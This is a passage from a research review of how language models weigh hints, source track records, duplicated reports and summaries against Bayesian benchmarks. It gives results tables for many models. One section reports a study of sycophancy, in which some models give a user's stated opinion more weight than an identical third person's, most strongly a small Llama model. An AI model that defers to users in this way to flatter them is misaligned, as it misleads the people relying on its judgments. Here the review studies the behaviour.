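We can work out how much flattening this would justify. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a probability d that the stated accuracy r is meaningless, and in that case expects the source to be right with probability m. For a single report, only the expected accuracy matters:

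effective accuracy = (1 − d) × r + d × m.

This replaces r in the benchmark. The natural choice for m is 25%, which assumes that a source with a meaningless accuracy figure is no better than guessing.

| Receiver | Shift at 5% | Shift at 25% | Shift at 95% | Rise from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | −1.85 | 0 | 4.04 | 5.89 |
| 10% doubt | −1.49 | 0 | 3.09 | 4.58 |
| 50% doubt | −0.64 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
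| 90% doubt | −0.11 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | 2.53 | 2.70 | 3.99 | 1.46 |
| Gemma 4-E2B | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 0.40 |

Doubt of 10% removes more than a fifth of the prescribed rise of 5.89, so that figure is too strict a standard for a receiver with any reason for suspicion. Matching the observed rises would take about 66% doubt for Qwen and 91% for Gemma. This kind of doubt shrinks every shift towards zero but never changes its sign, so it cannot make a receiver move towards an answer just because a guessing predictor named it.

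Positive shifts at stated accuracies at or below chance make sense only if the receiver expects a source with an unknown record to be quite accurate. The results at 5% and 95% would fit Gemma if it gave the stated figure a weight of 10% and otherwise assumed 66% accuracy. For Qwen, the weight would have to be 16% and the assumed accuracy 95%. A high expectation may be partly reasonable, because people usually mention a prediction when they think it is worth hearing. But 95% is very hard to defend for hard exam questions, and it would mean that Qwen relies less on a predictor described as 75% accurate than on one with no stated record. The hinted answers were correct on 44% of Qwen's questions and 40.5% of Gemma's. A receiver given these rates would be justified in shifting by only 0.86 on Qwen's questions and 0.71 on Gemma's.

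Doubt about a stated percentage also can't explain the shift in the dog's case, because the dog had no stated accuracy. Charitably, the models may have taken "my dog thinks" as a playful way for users to give their own opinion. The models would then be responding to the user, whose accuracy is also unknown.

Doubt explains the latitude results even less well. With a constant level of doubt, the effective accuracy can never change by more than the stated accuracy does. But when the stated accuracy rose 10 points, from 50% to 60%, Gemma 3 12B's switching point rose 15 points, from 77% to 92%.

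### When the opinion is the user's

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether a model that gives extra weight to users is flattering them or learning from them. They avoided stated accuracies and built the benchmark from each model's own probabilities. For an outcome X, such as a negotiation ending in a particular way, they asked the model how likely X was, and how likely the evidence would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of X that the model should report after seeing the evidence. Every input comes from the model, so the test doesn't depend on whether the model accepts a number from outside.

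The models failed this consistency test even before the prompt included anyone's opinion. The root-mean-square difference between the reported and implied probabilities was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers then added a sentence saying that either the user or a named third person believed X would happen. Compared with no stated opinion, the user's belief shifted GPT-4o mini by 0.40 in log-odds and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.15. Those shifts would suit a person who is right 60% or 54% of the time on a two-way question, so they aren't obviously excessive. Attributing the belief to the user instead of the third person added only 0.08 and 0.07. In the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, it added 1.16, while the third person's opinion had almost no effect. The prompt gave no reason to think the user knew more than the third person, so the difference between their effects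 is better evidence of sycophancy than the total shift.

Atwell and colleagues' second measure in *BASIL* is harder to interpret. It tests whether the user's opinion moves a model's estimate further from the Bayesian probability. The opinion increased the error when the model had already overshot that probability and reduced it when the model had undershot. In GPT-4o mini, the typical error rose by 10 points in the first case and fell by 10 in the second. But the Bayesian probability stays the same whether or not the prompt contains an opinion, so this measure treats the opinion as having no value as evidence. A model that correctly learned from a well-informed user would score as less rational whenever this raised its estimate above the original Bayesian probability.

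### Larger and newer models

Capable reasoning models can do the calculations needed to weigh evidence, so an inability to calculate no longer explains why they weigh it poorly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models eight invented protein classes, the prior probability of each, and the exact distribution of results for each of six possible experiments. The models had to update the probabilities as results came in. Without reasoning, they ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the correct class than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent open models came very close to the exact probabilities, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. For a version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simulation and again matched the ideal.

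These models were given an explicit probability exercise. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) came closer to ordinary reliance, because its models had to give an answer and decide how much to trust a statement. Each prompt listed a few numbers scattered around an unknown average, and the model had to predict the next one. The prompt also included a statement of where the average lay, to within about 10, whereas the individual numbers varied by about 60. The prompt then added the warning "There is a 10% chance that this statement is wrong." If the statement was wrong, the average could be anywhere from 100 to 999.

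The warning changes how the receiver should use the statement. If the stated value is 510 and the listed numbers are 470, 560 and 530, the statement is probably right, and the receiver should rely on it heavily. If the listed numbers are 810, 850 and 790, the statement is almost certainly one of the wrong ones. Doubt is useful here because the receiver can check the statement against the numbers, which it couldn't do with a single hint on an exam question.

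Nguyen and colleagues measured the value of the statement by how many extra numbers would have reduced the model's error by the same amount. For an ideal receiver, a statement certain to be right was worth 34.6 extra numbers, and one with a 10% chance of being wrong was worth 5.0. A receiver that kept 90% trust in the statement regardless of the numbers would gain the equivalent of only 0.3 extra numbers. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal receiver, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained about two-thirds as much. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the equivalent of only about one extra number.

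The statements in this test were wrong as often as the prompt said, so the good scores reflect better estimates as well as adherence to the stated number. But the test used only one level of reliability, and the prompt spelled out exactly what would follow if the statement were wrong. The test therefore doesn't show how GPT-6 Sol would use a predictor with a stated accuracy of 25% on an exam question. Reasoning alone wouldn't be enough there, because the small models in the experiment by Guo and colleagues also reasoned before they answered.

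Current models may also fail to discount information when the prompt doesn't mention its reliability. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines investment advice from seven recent models, which saw a client's profile and the client's answer to a question about risk tolerance. People answer such questions inconsistently. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's answers on two occasions, and R² the share of the variation in answers that the rest of the profile predicts. With independent errors, an adviser should respond to the answer only

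(ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

times as strongly as if it were free of error. A correlation of 0.5 and an R² of 0.25, for example, would give one third.

The study's benchmark was also 0.33. The researchers compared each model's ordinary advice with its advice after a note that the answer was highly reliable. Without the note, five of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, responded to the answer 96% to 100% as strongly as they did with it. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. So by default, all seven treated a noisy answer as much more reliable than it was, though they did respond to a note that the answer was unreliable.

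## Does recognising the more reliable source lead a model to follow it?

Recognising the more reliable source often doesn't lead a model to follow it. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models disputes between two sources with different track records. Eight of the models identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two records, one of those eight changed its answer every time and another never did.

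The benchmark has 500 invented scenarios, and the main results come from the 300 most tightly matched ones. In one scenario, the model has to say whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and two observers give conflicting reports of where it was at 12:00. The prompt also shows whether each observer's eight earlier reports were right. One observer was right seven times and the other four times.

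The researchers asked the models in separate requests which observer had the better record and which cabinet the evidence supported. They then swapped the two observers' records, kept everything else the same, and asked again. The table shows the results for the eight models. Each column after the first gives the change in choices, in percentage points, when the researchers varied one feature of the scenario.

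| Model | Identifies better source | Record swap | Event time | Independence | Evidence quality | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.7 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 55.0 | 8.7 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 9.2 | −13.8 |
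| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 69.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | 8.7 | 2.5 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −8.2 |

The other five models were smaller. They identified the better source less often, and none had a swap effect above 9 points.

Misreading the records doesn't explain the low swap effects. In scenarios where the model identified the better source both times, the effect was still only 6.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) described the source of a wrong hint as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. GPT-5.4 again responded little, whereas the rate at which a Gemma model adopted the hint rose from 1% to 59%.

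Still, picking the better of two records is an easy test, and a model can pass it without a good estimate of how reliable either source is. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 correctly rated their records as equal only 4% of the time, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% for GPT-6 Sol. Qwen3.8-27B gave the right number 60% of the time when asked how many of one observer's reports had been correct.

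The comparison between models isn't entirely fair, either. The researchers ran the Qwen models with reasoning turned off and the commercial models at their providers' default settings, which may explain some of the spread.

### What a 100-point change shows

The observer who was right half the time adds no information, so if the two cabinets are otherwise equally likely, the receiver should always follow the more reliable observer. Doing so produces a swap effect of 100 points, which GPT-6 Sol achieved.

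But the 10:00 record may make one cabinet more likely than the other. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 90% chance that the binder hasn't moved. If the better observer reports that it has, the odds that it is still in the original cabinet fall from 9 to 9/7, which is still a probability of 56%. The receiver therefore gives the same answer whichever observer has the better record, and its swap effect is zero even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

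This happens whenever the receiver is more than 87.5% sure that the binder stayed put. The threshold is lower if the receiver allows for the small sample. For example, Laplace's rule of succession adds one success and one failure to the record, which changes seven out of eight to eight out of ten, or 80%.

A low swap effect therefore doesn't prove that a model made a mistake. But at least two of the Qwen models probably did, because restating the facts and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised their swap effects to about 65 points without any new evidence.

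Even a swap effect of 100 points doesn't show how much weight a model gives to reliability. A different set of scenarios, in which both observers had equally good records, gives slightly more information about GPT-6 Sol. Raising both records from four correct reports to seven changed its choices by 94 points, so it was responding to how good the sources were as well as to which one was better. But with only two levels of reliability, the test can't show whether its response is properly graded.

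### What else changed the answers

A trusted record for 10:00 makes a report about 08:00 out of date, but not a report about 12:00. All eight models responded to this difference, and GPT-6 Sol did so almost perfectly.

The order of the paragraphs changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, in favor of whatever came last, though it should make no difference because every event has a time attached. The same model gave almost no weight to track records. Order changed GPT-5.4's choices by 14 points on average. It hardly mattered for reports about 08:00, but changed the model's choices by 26 points for reports about 12:00.

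The independence column compares two reports based on separate observations with two reports that repeat the same observation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded most strongly to this difference, and GPT-6 Sol barely responded. A weak response can be correct in a forced choice, because one report from a usually accurate observer may be enough to settle the answer, and reports from observers who do no better than chance are worthless even if they are independent. But GPT-5.4 responded to independence almost as strongly when both observers had been right only half the time.

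Evidence quality, such as whether a photograph showed all or only part of the binder's identifying tag, had the smallest effects overall.

These differences mostly disappeared when the researchers added a trusted record for 14:00. All eight models then gave the correct answer at least 96% of the time.

### When models give a rating instead of a choice

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used a graded version of the test. Two people in an invented village forecast a river's level each week, choosing between two possible outcomes. In a 20-week log, one had been right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then rated a new forecast from 0 to 100, depending on which person had made it.

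If the two outcomes are otherwise equally likely, the ratings should be about 90 for the better forecaster and 50 for the other, a gap of 40 points. With Laplace's rule, the gap would be 36. The measured gaps were 41 for Qwen3.5-27B, 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 29 for DeepSeek-V3, 19 for GPT-5 and 16 for Llama 3.3 70B.

So Qwen3.5-27B was close to ideal here, although its swap effect in the binder scenarios was under 1 point. Unlike in the binder scenarios, the model in the village task judged one source at a time, could reason briefly before answering, and had no earlier trusted record to consider. It isn't clear which difference matters most, but this model evidently doesn't always neglect track records.

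Guan also had the forecasters explain local events, such as a summer fever that one of them blamed on goat pens. Five of the six models believed such natural explanations 18 to 30 points more when they came from the better forecaster. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, this gap was as large as the one for river forecasts. That seems too generous, since skill at predicting water levels is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers. When the explanation involved spirits, the gap was at most 6 points in any model.

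### News sites and impossible statistics

With real sources, a model can misjudge how reliable a source is or fail to act on its own judgment. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these errors by asking 13 models to rate a news site before they reconsidered an answer. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with outside ratings of the sites, and the size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they seem to make both errors.

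The second correlation is hard to interpret because the size of an update also depends on how far the claim is from the model's first answer, so even an ideal receiver would score below 1. A cleaner test compares pairs of trials with the same question and equally distorted claims. When models were not asked for a rating, they moved further for the more reliable site in only 51% or 52% of these pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer models were no better, but the newest one tested was GPT-5.

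Models can fail to use the quality of evidence in the same way. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates and one disagreed with the rest. Sometimes the dissenter's statistics were impossible. For example, a customer-retention estimate from a sample of 2,400 had a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should have been more than 3 points wide.

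When asked to review that claim alone, all six models found the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 67% of the way from the other sources' average to the dissenter's figure when the statistics were impossible, and 68% when they were valid. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 48% and 58%. These averages somewhat overstate the models' failure to use what they can detect, because they cover three topics and the models seldom found the flaw in one of them even in isolation. But in the retention example, where detection was nearly perfect, the models that showed their reasoning questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of chats. When they did question it, they still backed the source about half the time or more.

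### What models assume when no reliability is stated

A receiver usually has no record of a source's past accuracy and must assume some level of reliability. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured this assumption in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, using two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip and judges which urn it came from. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its color. These reports are truthful 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't include this figure. The model must state how reliable it thinks the participant is.

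Let p be the share of red chips in the red urn, which is also the share of blue chips in the blue urn. If the participant is truthful with probability q, a report of red should raise the log-odds of the red urn by

log[(1 − p + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))].

When p is 70%, the shift is 0.85 for a participant who is always truthful, 0.49 for one who is truthful 80% of the time, and zero for one who is truthful half the time.

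Each model setting had 660 sessions, spread over 22 descriptions of the participant. The table gives the share of sessions in which models assumed each level of reliability, at low reasoning effort where there was a choice:

| Model | Exactly 50% | Another value | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39% | 2% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 92% | 1% |
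| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 93% | 7% |

GPT-5.6 Terra's assumptions average about 80%, which happens to be correct, but in nearly every session it either ignored the report or treated it as completely reliable.

Assuming 50% reliability means expecting a false report as often as a true one, so it is not a neutral assumption. A receiver who considers every reliability from 50% to 100% equally likely should use the average, 75%.

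The models' most common explanation was that they had no track record for the participant, but models that gave it chose different estimates. GPT-5.6 Luna chose 50%, while Claude Opus 5, which gave this explanation in one session, added that it had no reason to discount the participant's word and chose 90%. When the researchers scored the estimates over twelve rounds and revealed after each one whether the report had been true, the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5 moved from mostly assuming 50% to between 74% and 80%.

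Irrelevant descriptions of participants also affected trust. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna assumed a report was exactly 50% reliable in 46% of sessions with a participant described as Black, and in 9% with one described as white. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to training against the use of protected attributes, which they say leads the model to discard the report when it should only disregard the description. In the remaining sessions, the model trusted Black participants slightly more (85% compared with 81%), so an audit that left out the 50% answers would find a small bias in their favor. Over all sessions, however, the model trusted their reports less (69% compared with 78%).

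### Which sources models prefer

The type of source also affects which claim a model accepts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables came from different invented sources and disagreed on one fact. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers, but an academic title made little difference.

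This ranking is plausible as a default, but it can't show whether reliance is calibrated, because invented sources have no true accuracy to compare it with. The ranking is also fragile, since repeating a social media user's table was enough to reverse the preference for the government.

The source a model says is more credible doesn't reliably predict which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with the preferences shown in their answers, making 195 comparisons across models and pairs of source types. In 139, the model stated a stronger preference than its answers showed, but for the same source type. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. For example, Gemma 3 27B favored information from younger people in its answers, but chose older people when asked who was more credible.

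Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar mismatches with real publishers, journals and shops. They attached different names to equivalent content and asked twelve mostly small models to choose. Some preferences depended sensibly on the subject. The models chose the paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Other preferences were harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Mini favored news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but favored sources with more followers when choosing between articles. Models also gave different weight to a source's age depending on whether the prompt stated it in years or as a founding date.

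## How do models combine several noisy or overlapping reports?

The best current models combine overlapping reports almost perfectly when the prompt spells out how the reports are related. When the reports appear in ordinary text, most tested models treat copies of a report as extra evidence. Telling models to count each source only once helps some of them, but it can make good probabilities much worse.

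### Independent measurements

Suppose two thermometers read 20 and 23 degrees. Their errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 degree for the first thermometer and 2 for the second. An estimate that gives the first reading a weight of w is

w × 20 + (1 − w) × 23,

and the variance of its error is

w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2².

The variance is smallest where its derivative, 2w − 8(1 − w), equals zero, which gives w = 0.8. In general, the best weight for each reading is proportional to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The earlier formula for the ideal weight of advice is based on the same rule.

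The best estimate is therefore 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 23 = 20.6 degrees. Precisions add, so the estimate has a precision of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89.

A plain average would give 21.5 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.12, which is worse than using the first thermometer alone. A receiver that ignores reliability can therefore lose accuracy when it gets an extra measurement.

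### Text and blurred images

Psychologists study this kind of weighting by giving people two cues to the same quantity, such as sight and touch. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, adapted the method to nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. In three tasks, the models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, with each problem given as text, an image or both. A fourth task, judging the length of a conversation from its transcript, used only text. The researchers added noise by blurring the images, either by a constant amount or increasingly from trial to trial.

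They then combined each model's text-only and image-only answers in several ways to see how well the model could have done with both. One method gave the two answers equal weight, another used the fixed weights that best fitted the model's behavior, and a third weighted each type of answer by the inverse of its variance. A version of the third method also corrected each set of answers for systematic errors and allowed for correlation between them.

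Accurate models did not always weight the cues by their reliability. On the maze task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If those errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the image a weight of only 0.25%. But when the model had both, the image still influenced its answers. A 10% weight on the image would more than double the error, from 0.01 to 0.022.

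On the length-ratio task, many models appropriately gave the image less weight when it was blurred. Llama-4 Maverick outperformed the inverse-variance observer. This is possible because that observer is only the best of the weighted averages, while a model that sees both inputs may use one to interpret the other.

Ma and colleagues also scored whether models relied more on the range of earlier values when they should, for example when the current image was blurred. GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, 11.9 out of 15. But the score counts only the direction of each change, so a model can score well and still use the wrong weights.

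The researchers turned reasoning off where they could and set it to the minimum for GPT-5 Mini. Newer models that reason may do better, although a blurred image doesn't come with an error figure that they could put into the formula.

### When reports share an origin

The thermometer calculation changes if the errors are correlated, for example because both thermometers hang in the same patch of sun. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the second reading is zero, so the best estimate is the first reading, 20 degrees. A receiver that assumes independence will still estimate 20.6 degrees and will calculate a standard deviation of 0.89 for that estimate, when the true value is 1.06.

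Reports overlap completely when they copy the same observation. Suppose either A or B is true, with equal probability, and an observer who is right 70% of the time reports A. The odds of A become 7/3, or a probability of 70%. If two newspapers faithfully relay that report, the probability stays at 70% because there is still only one observation. If a second, independent observer with the same accuracy also reports A, the odds become 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, or a probability of 84%. A receiver that mistakes ten copies of one observation for ten independent observations will put the probability of A at 99.98%.

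Many reports fall between these extremes. If k estimates have normally distributed errors of equal size and each pair has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.3, ten estimates are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than 3.3. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies this reasoning to groups of AI agents. When many agents reported on the same underlying evidence, methods that assumed independence became severely overconfident, and adding genuinely independent evidence removed the problem. Using several different models doesn't guarantee independence, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, so agreement among debating models can be weaker evidence than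 it seems.

Even separate observations by one source overlap if nobody is sure how reliable that source is. Suppose a source has a record of two correct reports out of two, which Laplace's rule turns into a 3/4 chance of being right next time. When it reports A, the odds of A rise to 3. If it then makes a second observation that also favors A, there are two possibilities:

- If A is true, the source was right both times. The chance of this is 3/4 × 4/5 = 3/5, because being right the first time would improve its record to three out of three.
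- If A is false, the source was wrong both times. The chance of this is 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10, because being wrong the first time would make its record two out of three.

The odds of A are therefore 6. Two different sources with the same record would have given odds of 9. The second report from the same source adds less because a bad source could easily be wrong twice. The difference almost disappears when the source has a long record. If a source has been right 75 times out of 100, its first report multiplies the odds by 2.92 and its second by 2.85.

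### Copies in news and search results

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by one news report or by three identical reports from different outlets. In a third version, a note explained that the three reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims as true:

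| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Three copies of a story provide no more evidence than one, so the last column should match the first. Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated the copies as confirmation and made little use of the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted most claims when given one report, but rejected or declined to judge all of them when told that the three reports had a common origin. A plain table listing the common origin had nearly the same effect, reducing acceptance to 1%.

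Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets. The number of outlets is a poor guide to whether reports are independent when outlets reprint each other's stories.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found similar overcounting with real documents in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. Six open-weight models, with up to 14 billion parameters, answered yes-or-no questions after reading two documents supporting one answer and one supporting the other. Showing the lone document four times should not have increased the share of answers that agreed with it, but that share rose by 9 to 52 percentage points.

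For four of the models, the researchers also replaced the three extra copies with three different documents on the same side. The different documents usually moved the answers only slightly more than the copies did. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B's answers moved 42 points with copies and 44 with different documents. Mistral-7B distinguished the two better, and on a set of web questions its answers moved 37 points with copies and 53 with different documents. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors for documents like these, so the benchmark is only that a copy should add nothing, and it isn't clear how far four different documents should have moved the answers.

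Labeling the copies and adding a rule that each unit counts once clearly reduced the effect in only three of eight combinations of model and question set, and by no more than 11 points. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues repeated one wrong record eight times against two correct records with separate origins. The repetition lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 27 points, and explaining the shared origin and the rule lowered it by another 7. Deleting the duplicates from the input made the prompt identical to the one without repetition, so it removed the whole loss.

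The way a system divides text into records also affects the probability of an answer. Splitting 160 words of one document into four records raised the probability of that document's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate documents into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points. Some of the change came from the extra headings and labels around the records. With layout and length held fixed, the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points.

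Removing duplicates in advance requires finding them. The method that Metales and colleagues used to detect shared wording recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the versions that three language models had paraphrased. Sometimes no method could determine from the text alone whether two reports are independent. Two short reports that a bridge is closed might have identical wording whether both reporters went to look or one copied the other.

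Models may not account for overlap between reports even when they recognize it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical publications, some of which reported the same trial. In each of three sets of publications, the model identified the independent study in all ten attempts, but gave too much weight to the second report of the same trial in all five attempts to combine the evidence. In later sets, an instruction to group publications by study reduced this error from four of five attempts to none. The samples are tiny, but the track-record experiments show the same gap between recognizing information and using it.

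### Comparing models with exact posteriors

These experiments can show that a model counts a copy as new evidence, but not whether its final probability is right. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses problems with exact answers. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact, with a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%, and two sources. Each source formed a view of the fact, which could be wrong, and then issued three reports of that view, each of which could contain an error.

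Every report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one report from a source is right and whether another report from that source is right. At a dependence of 0, the three reports have the same source label but err independently, and at 1 they always agree. The prompt gave all of these numbers, so the right answer to every problem could be calculated with Bayes' rule.

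The table expresses evidence in units of one independent report. The "all six" column gives the correct probability of "yes" when each of the two sources says "yes" three times and the prior is 50%. The last column gives the estimated weight that Claude Haiku 5.5 placed on three agreeing reports from one source.

| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three | Probability after all six | Weight in Haiku 5.5 |
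|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 98% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 89% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 83% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 78% | 2.9 |

When the dependence is 0.3 or 0.6, the third report adds little because two agreeing reports already make the source's view fairly clear. The main remaining doubt is whether that view is correct, which more reports from the same source can't resolve.

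The strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (both at low reasoning effort), came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. The related GPT-6 Sol had barely responded to independence in the binder scenarios, but those required a choice instead of a probability. Haiku 5.5, with reasoning off, counted agreeing reports too heavily at every level. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, repeated the prior in about half of its answers.

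Real sources don't come with a stated correlation. When Shao and colleagues replaced the dependence figures with one of four verbal levels, Opus 5.5 matched the original posterior in only 32% of problems and GPT-6.1 Sol in only 44%. The prompt no longer contained enough information to calculate that posterior, so the misses weren't necessarily mistakes. Opus 5.5 still came fairly close at a dependence of 0.3, where it treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones instead of 1.70.

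### Does a count-once rule improve the probabilities?

Shao and his co-authors also told the models to use only the first report from each source and ignore the rest. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the exact posterior, in percentage points, without and with this rule:

| Dependence | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, without | With the rule | Haiku 5.5, without | With the rule |
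|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | about 0 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | about 0 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave worse answers because they followed the rule exactly. The rule is correct only when the reports are completely dependent. At lower levels of dependence it discards real evidence, and at a dependence of 0 it would have made their best yes-or-no choice correct 7 percentage points less often. Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level, but the rule helped it only when preventing the overcounting improved its answers more than discarding evidence hurt them.

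A model can also improve without following the rule. At a dependence of 0, GPT-6 Luna's typical error fell from 28 to 25 points with the rule, although it almost never gave the answer the rule implied unless that answer was the prior. The rule made no clear difference at the other dependence levels.

A milder note said that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It caused almost no loss of accuracy in any of the four models, but it didn't help much either. When the reports were fully dependent, it reduced Haiku 5.5's typical error only from 18 to 17 points, compared with 3 for the strict rule. Listing the reports under source headings also changed little on average.

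The strong models would have lost less accuracy under a rule that discarded less information. If each source gets one vote, decided by the majority of its three reports, a model that follows the rule exactly has a typical error of 14 points at a dependence of 0, instead of 21.

### Training models to follow provenance

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead of the prompt. Their problems included the prior, each source's past record, and links showing which reports were derived from others. The exact posterior accounted for uncertainty about each source's reliability, as in the earlier example of a source with two correct reports.

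They trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini in two ways. Ordinary training taught the models the exact probability for separate sets of reports. Provenance training added a penalty if a relay changed the model's answer, or if a new observation changed it by the wrong amount. The table gives the results on new problems, with the first two rows in log-odds:

| Measure | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, provenance | Phi, ordinary | Phi, provenance |
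|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after eight relays (ideal 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in response to a new observation (ideal 0) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Distinction between a copy and a new report (ideal 1) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

A change of 1.01 is enough to move a receiver from 70% to 87% without any new evidence. The last row shows that the provenance-trained models distinguished copies from new observations about three-quarters as strongly as Bayes' rule prescribes, while the ordinary models barely distinguished them. The provenance-trained models therefore hadn't just become less responsive to everything.

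The final probabilities improved only in some settings. On unfamiliar kinds of problems without relayed reports, they were no closer to the exact posterior, and Qwen's were slightly further away. But in a simulation where relayed reports returned over three rounds, the error in the final log-odds fell by at least 64% in Qwen and 79% in Phi. Part of that gain may come from practice with relayed reports, which ordinary training had not included. Huang and colleagues also gave the models correct links between reports, which ordinary documents often lack.

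## What changes when evidence arrives as a summary or in hedged words?

A summary can give the right estimate while leaving out how much evidence supports it. "About 75% heads" could describe 4 tosses or 400, and new results should change an estimate based on 4 tosses far more than one based on 400. When models answer without reasoning, most give a summary a different weight from the records behind it. Some of the strongest models weigh both equally, and reasoning largely fixes the problem in others if the summary states its counts. Models also discount hearsay and some hedged claims, but by varying amounts, and they don't always interpret a hedge as its writer meant it.

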